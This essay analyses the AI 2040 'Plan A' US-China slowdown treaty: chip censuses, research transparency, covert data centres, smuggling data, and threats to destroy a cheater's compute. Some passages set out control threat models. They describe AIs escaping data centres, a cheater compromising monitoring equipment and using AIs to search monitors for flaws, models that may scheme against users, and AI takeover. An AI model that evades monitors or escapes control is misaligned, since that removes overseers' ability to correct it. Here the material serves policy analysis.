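The plan can tolerate a few missing chips, but inspectors at declared sites have to work out whether a busy, legal data centre is doing a forbidden kind of research. That is much harder than confirming that the machines are off, or that a country has no more of them than it did last year. The number of chips to track also grows every year, as does the potential damage if the deal collapses. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls this extra compute "dry tinder", because its owners could quickly turn it to AI research once the rules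 had gone. To address this, the plan would let each country destroy the other's newer computers.

*Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version of the plan that limited compute instead of algorithms would be more enforceable. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a supporter of that version guessed that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Another commenter wanted the two countries to destroy a large part of the existing chips, the chip factories and the machines that equip them. He trusted governments to control physical objects, but doubted that regulating algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

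One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about secret projects. He argued that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage in a world full of legal AI, but might bring a lot in a world that had given up its chips. The commenter thought spies would probably find such a project, and that whoever owned the hidden chips would expect to be bombed. The author was not sure which approach was better.

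### Publishing the research

Plan A polices algorithms mostly by making companies publish them. Under "total research transparency", as Planned Obsolescence explains it, everyone else can see anything that an AI researcher inside a company can see. That includes training code, model designs and experimental results. Outsiders can also run any experiment the company's staff can. The main exceptions are customers' data and the model weights, which the company's researchers can't see directly either.

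The blog's author works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and had just spent months collecting information from AI companies for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to decide in advance what it wanted to know and justify each question. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form people could not read, but it could not ask for a detailed description of how the company trained them. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and companies could redact whatever they chose. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without seeing the plans, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

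If everything were in the open, outsiders could look for weaknesses themselves. The blog argues that enforcement would become almost trivial. Even fairly vague rules could work, because researchers at rival companies would notice when somebody broke the spirit of a rule and would have every reason to complain. Companies would also find it much harder to train a secret loyalty into a model that a government or an army relied on.

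A cheater could read the same papers. In the scenario's example from 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job from relatively little data. As intended, openness lets people all over the world quickly notice the discovery and start to argue about it, but by then the method is already public. AI 2040 acknowledges that continual learning would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. A ban would stop its use only at declared sites, so an undeclared data centre could still use it.

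The plan also aims to slow research through publication, since a company has less reason to look for a breakthrough it can't keep to itself. Some readers doubted this would work, because a company that publishes first still has a head start and many researchers like to publish. According to a comment below the announcement, Romeo Dean, who wrote AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, found the point about researchers compelling when an interviewer put it to him. He said that the "load-bearing part" of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. The plan would then depend more on regulators, who would have to stop a dangerous line of research after everyone had read about it.

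Another commenter wanted the opposite policy. He proposed restricting the most advanced research to people with security clearances, making it a serious crime to spread it, and stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. This would keep discoveries away from criminals and small groups. But someone replied that the American and Chinese governments are the two parties best able to run a large secret project, and both would know everything. If either learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, it could use it in secret while its inspectors kept visiting the other. The commenter agreed that this would be very bad, and said that the main benefit of secrecy was delay. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter controls if the political will appeared, but thought that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to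 judge the risks.

### Would China sign, and what would it be signing?

Alexander says China signs in the scenario because it shares the American worry that AI is moving too fast, and because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would suit it. China also insists on being able to verify American compliance. Kokotajlo says the talks fail in the scenario's short alternative stories because the United States won't allow this.

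*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay published soon after the scenario, doubts that China will see itself as the loser. The essay estimates that the United States leads in AI models by perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other areas. A rising and confident country may not believe that it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid being left behind.

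One of the plan's authors replied that the argument would be significantly weaker if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but that the Americans would then have more reason to want a deal, since the country falling behind generally does. This explains why whichever country is behind would want to sign, but not why both would want to at the same time. The country ahead would have to fear its own AI, or what a few people at home could do with it, and the United States would have a lot to lose. Planned Obsolescence notes that publishing all the research would nearly wipe out some extraordinarily valuable trade secrets and give up a large part of the American lead over China.

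AI 2040 puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at only 5–20%. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects a slowdown in one country to slow the other, because much of China's progress builds on American progress.

The essay's main criticism is that Plan A describes in great detail how each country would see what the other was doing, but hardly explains how they would decide what to forbid. In the continual-learning dispute, Chinese regulators think the new method is fine and American regulators want to ban it. The US president telephones Xi Jinping, and the two "bargain and threaten" and "yell at each other" until Xi agrees to a ban if the Americans accept one too. The scenario's general rule is that a training practice is banned everywhere when most countries, weighted by their bargaining power, think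 it unsafe.

International agreements usually exist to limit that kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure is supposed to do. The essay asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A plan author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better idea. He thought even the loose version would be significantly better than no deal. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs who distrusted each other constantly discussed the details of a shared campaign. On this view, daily phone calls among hundreds of officials would matter more than the treaty itself.

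The lack of a procedure limits what an inspector can report. An inspector can report a breach of a FLOP limit, but if the rule is that countries must avoid whatever most of them consider unsafe, the inspector can only describe what is happening and leave politicians to decide whether it is a breach. Planned Obsolescence argues that such flexible rules have an advantage, because nobody has to foresee every loophole. But they also let a government deny that it has broken them, which will be most tempting when the breach is valuable.

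The essay also raises a concern about privacy. Under Plan A, people use AI for nearly everything, and most of it runs on computers that governments can monitor through optical taps. According to the essay, the plan lets providers promise to keep no record of users' conversations on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Providers could make a weaker, probabilistic promise on up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion could run with no promise. If the countries built up to all three limits, the strongest guarantee would cover about a millionth of the total. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines.

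The author who replied argued that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown. He added that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private use. Auditors would then have fewer records to check when something looked wrong, and more AI would run on unmonitored machines.

Alexander answered a broader version of the complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, after several people called chip tracking Orwellian. A chip register is indeed modest, since it records where each chip is and who owns it. The narrower complaint is harder to dismiss because it concerns the taps, which could reveal what people say to the AI.

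### When officials explain the evidence away

The AI Futures Project wrote an appendix on how its own plan could fail. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, the monitoring works in these imagined disasters, but the people who receive the results respond badly to them. Regulators stay too deferential to the companies they oversee. Officials approve safety cases and underestimate the risks because they are biased towards their own success. In one version, a leader convinces himself that it is time to scale up and dares the rest of the world to stop him.

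The essay comes from Algorism, a project that promotes a code of conduct for people and AI systems and so has a reason to read the appendix this way. The essay's remedy is a set of six commitments, beginning with truthfulness, which would do little to restrain a leader who had already decided to defy everyone. But its point about incentives is good. The threat of losing its computers may deter a government from cheating on purpose, but it has much less effect on an official who has convinced himself that nothing is wrong.

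Failure could also be more mundane. The commenter who wanted to destroy the chip factories imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer, and that the paper is too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. They write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, including some about a floating data centre that is harming fish. By the time the regulator has opened talks with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the method. Months later there are signs that models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme against their users, and the president has to threaten other leaders over a number that most of them have never heard of. In this story, governments have early warnings but don't press for the missing details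 because nobody thinks they are worth a diplomatic fight.

One AI 2040 author puts the chance that the deal will dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040 at around 50%. Even the estimate behind the census depends on how officials read the evidence, because it counts the chips that China could divert before the United States had *unambiguous* evidence of a violation. Ambiguous evidence would probably turn up much sooner. An American official who found a 1% discrepancy in the Chinese records would have to decide whether it was theft, bad bookkeeping or a secret project, knowing that an accusation could end the deal.

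## AI 2040: how large a secret project could be

Whether a 1% discrepancy in the chip records justifies a diplomatic crisis depends on what a country could do with 1% of the world's AI compute. In its supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world total (80% interval) without leaving unambiguous evidence.

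Out of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of about 1.5 million. One author stresses that the estimate does not yet account for detection. This confused a reader, because the estimate already assumes that the United States lacks clear evidence. The two claims seem to concern different times, since the estimate covers chips that go missing before the deal, and spies or inspectors may still find the project once it is running. The scenario's story uses about 500,000, a third of the median.

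Beijing could start more than a year ahead, but the extra time would help less than one might expect. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the stock in the scenario slightly more than doubles every year. If a project diverted the same share of each year's new chips, each earlier year would add less than half as much as the one after it, so even an unlimited head start would not quite double the total from a one-year start.

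To estimate a date for the secret project, AI 2040 combines its estimate of the number of hidden chips with a model of AI progress and an allowance for research that leaks to the project. One author says that many on the team had different intuitions while writing this part, and that they are still quite unsure about it.

### The project under the dam

A side branch of *AI 2040* follows a covert Chinese programme, built under a hydroelectric dam, that probably fails. A dam would be a good hiding place. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, so 500,000 of them would need about 700 megawatts. Each of the 32 main turbines at the Three Gorges Dam produces that much at full output. A data centre inside such a dam could draw the output of one turbine without using any power line that a satellite could photograph. The river could carry off the heat,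 since the Yangtze averages about 14,000 cubic metres a second there and 700 megawatts would warm it by roughly a hundredth of a degree. Chips made in 2028 would probably need much less power for the same computing.

At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for Norvia's chips, the whole project performs 2 × 10^20 useful operations a second. It would finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 500,000 seconds, or about six days. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. That is three times the rate per chip assumed here, perhaps because Epoch assumes lower-precision arithmetic. At that rate, the training run would take less than two days.

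Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. If it had the data and the methods, the project under the dam could therefore match the training run of a leading 2026 model in under a week and do about 60 such runs a year.

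But it would start in 2029 or 2030, when the companies operating legally in the scenario are close to automating AI research, and it would try to reach superintelligence. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader recalls that the fictional company in AI 2027 used 4 × 10^28 FLOP to produce Agent-5. The table applies the assumptions above to both sizes of run.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Power | 10^26 FLOP run | 4 × 10^28 FLOP run |
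|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (low end) | 0.1% | 280 MW | 14 days | 16 years |
| 500,000 (the story) | 0.25% | 700 MW | 6 days | 6 years |
| 1.5 million (median) | 0.75% | 2,100 MW | 2 days | 2 years |
| 2.8 million (high end) | 1.4% | 3,900 MW | 1 day | 1 year |

A project also needs chips for experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A secret laboratory that used its chips for a single six-year training run would have none left to test its methods.

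### Why a decade

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement worked out from the dam branch that the covert project would overtake top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. The pause begins in early 2030, and in the branch with no deal, superintelligence arrives in 2031. He could not see why the covert project would need more than ten years to do the last year of work.

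An AI 2040 author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the project has very little of it. In an open race, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research and development, giving companies 200 times as much compute as the project. If progress were proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years to match one year of the companies' work, but returns to compute diminish and the project can learn from published research. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, matching that year of work would take the project about 14 years, until 2044.

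The square-root rule is only a sketch, not the team's model. Applied to the median project of 1.5 million, it gives about eight years and a finish in 2038, two years before the plan is due to end. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that, by the team's calculation, even 1.5% of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade". That does not fit the rule at all, though the team may have good reasons for it. Still, the story's half million is favorable to the plan, and a project three times as large would be well within the team's own range.

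Alexander bases the pace of the whole plan on how long cheating would take. If a cheater needs more than ten years, the two countries should get what they want from the deal in less time, by about 2040 in the scenario.

Chips also wear out. A commenter on the announcement believed that most fail after about five years of use, and did not recall the supplement addressing this. If he is right, a project that could not replace its chips would have lost most of them well before 2044. Running them gently or keeping spares would make the supply last longer, but would leave the project with less compute at any one time.

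### What smugglers have already managed

Chip smuggling is probably the closest thing to a test of the estimate, because smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips past a government that was trying to stop them. Epoch AI used two methods to reach its median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. One added up the chips that indictments and press investigations had described leaving the legal supply chain, then adjusted for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each seemed to handle, which gave about 700,000. The two figures should be close, because a smuggled chip normally has to be both diverted and resold.

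Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much chip smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter is detected, with a range from 10% to 80%. The guess is based partly on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects the rate for chips to be higher than for some other illicit trades because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments, although those chips will already be gone.

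A treaty census would face much the same puzzle as the one at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They may be in China, or there may be an innocent explanation, and the low end of Epoch AI's range for this case is zero.

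Turning a suspicion into a case can take a long time. In the biggest indictment, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The prosecutors say explicitly that $510 million worth reached China, but other passages suggest they think at least half of the chips did. US officials had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges became public.

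On-site inspections can fail too. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s, big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff. Epoch AI includes this order in its tally, which leaves out attempts that are known to have failed. Quartz reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce official, contradicted him.

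The smugglers moved a larger share of the world's compute than *AI 2040* predicts the Chinese state would hide. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was roughly 3% of global compute at the end of 2025, twice the top of the scenario's range. A project that hid 3% in 2029 would have 6 million H100-equivalents, twelve times as many as the project under the dam.

That comparison is too harsh on the plan in some ways. The smugglers had two years, and nobody was jointly auditing the factories. Selling the chips is legal once they are in China, so the dealers could advertise. Many of the chips probably went to commercial data centres that inspectors would have little trouble finding. Quartz describes Chinese firms' plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts, which a journalist would have been unlikely to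 learn about if they were a well-kept military secret.

On the other hand, the smugglers were mostly private traders, and a government could also divert chips from its own factories without moving them across a border. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips also rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, almost as many in one year as the dam project has in total. With a world stock about nine times as large by 2029, a competent state ought to be able to obtain more than half a million, so the median of 1.5 million seems easier to defend.

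Estimates of China's total compute are also too rough to expose a project of this size. If 660,000 is a third of the total, as Epoch AI says, China has about 2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* cites a count of about 2.7 million, based on shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western cloud computing. The rented machines may explain much of the difference. The article also estimates how much compute China's AI work needs and gets about 2.8 million, though by its own account this involves a lot more guessing. An estimate based on known workloads would leave out a secret project, so its agreement with the 2.7 million count doesn't rule one out.

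### Counting chips or searching for buildings

The alternative is to look for the data centre itself. In *AI 2040*'s favour, big ones are conspicuous. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Yet the paper estimates that its public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers worldwide covers only 10–20% of those that exist. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can intercept messages, so they would presumably find more. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that these agencies develop and deploy ways to monitor AI compute without the other country's help, which suggests that there is still work to do.

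Satellites can see construction, cooling equipment and power lines, and grid records may show an unexplained load. A government that wanted to avoid this could put its chips in a steelworks that already had a large substation, or in an aluminium smelter. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that diverted 700 megawatts to chips would make over 400,000 fewer tonnes a year, and analysts would have to notice that the metal was missing.

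Splitting the project across many sites would make it even harder to detect. Fifty sites with 10,000 chips each would draw about 14 megawatts apiece, which is ordinary for a factory. Training one model across all fifty used to be impractical, but developers are getting better at training across distant data centres. But more sites would mean more guards, engineers and suppliers who knew something about the project, so splitting it up would hide it from satellites better than from informers.

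These difficulties are the main argument for tracking chips instead. Inspectors who count chips as they leave the factory don't need to guess what kind of building will house them. Chips are also closer to what the treaty is meant to control. But tracking does little good once a chip has dropped out of the records, unless its location can still be verified through the chip itself. Otherwise, inspectors have to go back to looking for buildings and relying on spies.

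The longer a covert project runs, the more likely spies are to find it. One commenter on the announcement thought it over 70% likely that espionage would uncover such a project, although he was imagining a world that had destroyed its chip factories. Spread over 14 years, a 70% chance is equivalent to about 8% a year. At that rate, if the project needed only three years, spies would have a 23% chance of finding it in time. So the argument about detection also depends heavily on the estimate that the project would take a decade.

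The authors also expect detection to improve. One says that by 2040 the countries in the scenario are very confident that no covert project exists, thanks to lie detectors and ways of checking AI work without exposing private data. He is less sure that they would find a project of this size without such technology, but still thinks it very likely. In another reply, one author sees about a two-thirds chance of getting such lie detectors if AI pauses at the level of top human experts, and says that they are not particularly important to whether Plan A is a good idea. They matter somewhat more than that if confidence that nobody is cheating depends partly on them.

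### What an ambiguous alarm is worth

Real evidence of smuggling is often ambiguous, as the trade figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* show. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI calls this discrepancy consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs reporting errors could also explain some of it.

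Suppose American analysts put the chance of a secret Chinese project at 10% before a discrepancy like this turns up during the treaty. Suppose also that such a discrepancy appears 60% of the time when there is a project and 20% of the time when there isn't. Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve a project, and 60 of those would produce a discrepancy. Of the 900 without a project, 180 would also produce one. There is a project in only 60 of the 240 cases with a discrepancy, so the discrepancy raises the chance of a project from 10% to 25%.

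Matching records would have lowered the chance only to about 5%, so they would not have settled much either.

The result depends heavily on what people believed beforehand. An official who started at 40% would now be at 67%, while one who started at 2% would be at 6%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same customs data, but the first may want to threaten Beijing, while the second will probably ask for corrected figures.

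A second alarm would raise the analysts' estimate of the probability of a secret project from 25% to 50%, but only if it were independent of the first. Satellite images of an unexplained power line might qualify, but another report based on the same Malaysian records would not. To go from 10% to 95%, the analysts would need evidence 171 times as likely to appear if there were a project as if there were not. Photographs of the server racks, or an engineer who defected with the purchase orders, might be strong enough.

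False alarms would also become likely over time. If a China that complied with the treaty had a 20% chance of triggering one each year, it would have an 89% chance of triggering at least one within ten years. Inspectors could raise the threshold for an alarm to reduce false ones, but a real secret project could then grow larger before it triggered an alarm.

### Doing more with fewer chips

These estimates all assume that each hidden chip is about as useful as it would be under methods like today's. Several readers disputed that assumption. One quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who thinks the path to human-level AI depends on researchers experimenting with small models and publishing what they find. Byrnes expects that once the right approach is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. In that case, a secret project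 would need far fewer than 500,000 chips.

Another commenter replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having large amounts of compute, so a small laboratory is unlikely to stumble on such an approach. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone answered a similar worry by saying that big jumps in AI design that work with far less compute than the leading systems have historically been rare. They would worry more if there were some reason to expect people to put much more effort into finding such jumps under Plan A.

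There may be a breakthrough in algorithms. Under the plan, as Alexander describes it, billions of AIs as capable as top human geniuses spend years on alignment, and one of the plan's authors concedes that it is probably impossible to solve alignment without some algorithmic progress as a side effect. Regulators would watch this work and try to steer it away from dangerous discoveries. But past breakthroughs came at the rate that a few thousand human researchers could produce them, and it is hard to see why that rate should still hold with billions of AIs doing research.

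Leaked research is a more ordinary version of the problem, and AI 2040's main answer is its plan's preference for more chips over better algorithms. It adds that some improvements are hard to copy even when the papers are public, such as huge libraries of training tasks or software designed around particular hardware. That seems right but incomplete. A reader asked what would stop a secret project from recreating the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use. A ban might even help such a project by showing which methods the regulators thought were powerful.

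The reader who questioned the decade also wondered why the project has to build expert-level AI when such AI is legal and widespread by the mid-2030s. If the project stole a copy of a legally built model, it would have much less left to do. Because AIs might escape, Alexander proposes keeping data-centre connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and searching people for USB drives. Those measures would also hinder theft, but they would work less well if the thief were the government that owned the building, so the foreign auditors would have to monitor what leaves it.

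One reader raised a third objection by comparing the hidden chips with the human brain. He assumed that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and calculated that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could match between 1.5 and 6 million brains. He imagined a project raising a simulated brain at 100 times normal speed, so that it lived through 25 years in three months. On his assumption, 25 years of thought takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. The project under the dam could do that many in a little over an hour if they could all run in parallel, which might not be possible.

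One author replied that this was another reason to add chips instead of improving algorithms. That reasonably defends letting legal compute grow, but it does not make the hidden stock too small for a brain-like AI. The world is protected from that because nobody knows how to write one. Evolution also did a great deal of work before any child started learning, and nobody knows how much of it a programmer would have to repeat.

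The project might not have to rely on its own chips for long, either. A commenter who preferred dismantling the chip industry argued that a secret project in Plan A needs only to build a smarter AI than anyone else has. The project could then use that AI to plan how to seize a few percent of the legal data centres, and connect the AI to the robots and drones the boom had already produced. A few percent of the legal stock would be many times what China had hidden.

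## AI 2040: the threat to destroy a cheater's computers

A government that could take over legal data centres would have little need for a hidden one. In *AI 2040*, the stock of chips keeps growing throughout the deal, and by 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030. A country that expelled its inspectors and used its declared chips for AI research could move far faster than any hidden laboratory. The plan tries to prevent this by letting each country destroy the other's computers.

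### Why breaking out could pay

Nuclear arms control can survive a good deal of cheating because a few extra missiles don't protect the cheater from retaliation. If the Soviet Union had secretly kept fifty missiles it had promised to scrap, American submarines could still have destroyed its cities. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon similarly points out that the United States can't safely invade North Korea, despite having thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy.

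A lead in AI might protect the cheater, because whoever reached superintelligence first might be able to disable the other side's weapons before they could be used. In the Norvia example, a larger gain from cheating required a higher chance of detection, and a decisive strategic advantage is an enormous gain. It also makes late detection useless, because the rival can no longer undo the violation. By contrast, a nuclear cheater caught a year late still faces sanctions and a rival that can rearm.

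The deal is therefore stable only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time.

Leaders can be slow to decide even in an emergency. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba six days after he learned of the Soviet missiles there.

Fearon doubts that AI would let a country escape nuclear retaliation. The country would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence, and he thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time, in thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The defender could add decoys, or move its missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a city.

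On this view, a country that noticed a breakout too late could still threaten nuclear war over its vital interests, so the cheater would gain much less. But many of these countermeasures take time, and a very fast breakout might not leave enough. Fearon also says he has no considered views on AI systems that act on their own against their owners. Karl Mueller adds in another chapter that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may still attack.

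Daniel Kokotajlo sees fear of AI as a different restraint on cheating. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he says that nuclear weapons almost never harm the country that owns them, but that under current conditions AI is more likely than not to turn on its makers. A government that believed this would see much less to gain from a breakout. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement replied that fear of AI only affects where the two countries set the limit, and that each could still gain power by going slightly beyond it. Someone else thought countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain from cheating.

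### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

Under the arrangement *AI 2040* calls mutually assured compute destruction, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China puts its own in Canada, next to the United States. If China detects an American breakout, it can bomb the data centres in Mongolia without attacking American soil. Kokotajlo hopes this would let a country destroy its rival's computers without bloodshed or a third world war.

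Each country's chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other. A chip could hold a key for verifying that messages came from the rival government, and each message would carry a date so that nobody could reuse an old one. The chip would stop when its latest message expired. China could therefore halt the American chips by no longer sending messages, unless the Americans had found a way to disable the switch.

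If each message lasts a week, a cheater who has just received one can keep computing for seven days after the rival stops sending them. Messages that lasted an hour would stop the cheater sooner, but a broken cable could then shut down much of the economy.

Kokotajlo wants progress to be reversible, so that if the deal collapsed, both countries would return roughly to where they were before it. Each country therefore keeps enough chips in "cold storage", beyond the other's reach, to match what it had before the deal.

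The host countries have to agree too. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign actors. One reader quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason was that Canada was a soft target for the United States. In the article's view, this is not an especially hard part of the plan, provided the economics work out. But money might not be enough, since a host that controlled the power supply could shut the data centres down itself, or threaten to.

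Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, liked that the scheme, if it works, would let any one of two to five powers trigger a "global compute winter". He preferred this to a system that let the same powers cut off people they disliked while exempting themselves. But a government could also use the scheme for blackmail. It could threaten to stop a rival's chips unless the rival made trade concessions, and only the certainty of losing its own chips would deter it.

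### A year of progress in fourteen hours

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the extra chips could make a breakout too fast to stop. In the AI Futures Project's figures, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, and more slowly after that. Davidson estimates that this would mean a hundredfold increase by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project also estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

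A hundredfold rise is two tenfold steps, so an explosion would go 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and 5⁴ = 625 times as fast in 2040. The table assumes that the explosion would have taken a year in 2030 and that the rival needs six days in all to detect it, decide and act.

| | 2030 | 2033 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World compute (2030 = 1) | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Speed of the explosion (2030 = 1) | 1 | 25 | 625 |
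| Length of the explosion | 1 year | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Outcome of a six-day response | 359 days to spare | 9 days to spare | more than 5 days late |

On these figures, a six-day response becomes too slow in the autumn of 2033. It would be fast enough in 2040 only if the explosion would take more than ten years at 2030's level of compute.

Even if research speeds up less as compute grows, the six-day response would still arrive too late in 2040. Under the square-root rule applied earlier to the project under the dam, a tenfold rise in compute speeds up research only about threefold. A year of progress would then take 37 days in 2033 and just under four days in 2040.

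A commenter on the forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that extra chips cannot speed up some parts of research, such as a week's wait for the result of an experiment. If such waiting made up just 2% of the original year, or about a week, the explosion would take about eight days in 2040, and the six-day response would be barely fast enough. The amount of unavoidable waiting in AI research is therefore at least as important as the number of chips.

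The breakout time also includes the time it takes to turn a better AI into power over the rival. Fearon thinks this stage is slow, because even a brilliant weapon design needs factories and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. But in *AI 2040* the world has enormous numbers of robots by the late 2030s, so this stage would probably go faster than he expects.

Banned algorithms shorten the breakout further, because the research is public and a cheater could start using all the forbidden methods at once. The number of countries and companies with enough chips for a fast intelligence explosion grows during the 2030s, and each has reason to worry that another will go first. A government that expects a rival to break out soon may want to do so before it.

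How much this counts against the plan depends on how dangerous the alternative is. If an intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of causing human extinction, a faster one could not make matters much worse. Davidson contrasts this with a world where the risk of extinction was 10% and a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion. In that world, the chips built under the plan could cause the disaster that the plan was meant to prevent.

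### Noticing in time and striking in time

A cheater that prepared for detection could gain even if inspectors noticed within days. In Davidson's version, the cheater compromises the monitoring equipment and starts the intelligence explosion in secret, then keeps copying the improved model and its research to somewhere safe. It also prepares to defend its own data centres and attack its rival's. The cheater then keeps its head start even if the rival bombs its data centres.

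By then the cheater could also have millions of expert-level AIs searching the monitoring system for flaws. Davidson proposes that AIs everywhere refuse such work, but he concedes this is tricky because the engineers who strengthen the system need to look for the same flaws.

The cheater could also slow the strike by disrupting the rival's forces and flying in troops to defend the data centres. To prevent this, Davidson suggests barring the United States from having a military presence in or near the country that hosts its computers. Chinese forces just across the border would then face very little opposition, but the United States would have to trust China not to seize the chips instead of destroying them.

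If Europe caught up and became a third power, it would presumably have to put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then depend on China to destroy some of Europe's compute. China and Europe could also cheat together.

Destroying 99% of the world's compute in 2040 would still leave as much as there was in 2033, enough for an intelligence explosion in about two weeks. Slowing the explosion to a year, as in 2030, would mean destroying 99.99%, roughly everything outside cold storage. An attacker would also have to destroy the chip factories, or the cheater could quickly replace what it had lost. The robots that could rebuild the factories would have to be destroyed as well. The plan therefore confines them to special economic zones that the rival can easily destroy. Davidson estimates that carrying out the threat would mean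 destroying the vast majority of the physical economy.

### Whether the victim would strike

Davidson's biggest worry is that the cheated country might not carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation, which stops countries from attacking in nuclear deterrence, could here stop the victim from punishing the cheat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres in Mongolia, the United States would destroy the Chinese ones in Canada. China could instead keep its computers and join the race.

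Racing may look better to China than mutual destruction because of the chips in cold storage. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040, China has 20% and everyone else has 45%. Their shares of the compute in cold storage are 80%, 8% and 12%. Mutual destruction would leave only the cold-storage chips, so China would go from having slightly more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

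A crude calculation shows how much China would have to fear an AI takeover to justify destroying the computers. Suppose that, if AI doesn't take over first, each country's chance of winning a race equals its share of the two countries' combined compute. Suppose also that Beijing regards losing to the United States as no better than losing to AI. If China races at once, its chance of winning is 20/55, or 36%. If it destroys the computers and then races with what is left, its chance is 8/88, or 9%. Since racing at once gives China four times the chance of winning, it should strike only if racing at once also makes an AI takeover far more likely. If the slower race had a 20% risk of takeover, the risk in the fast race would have to exceed 80% to justify a strike.

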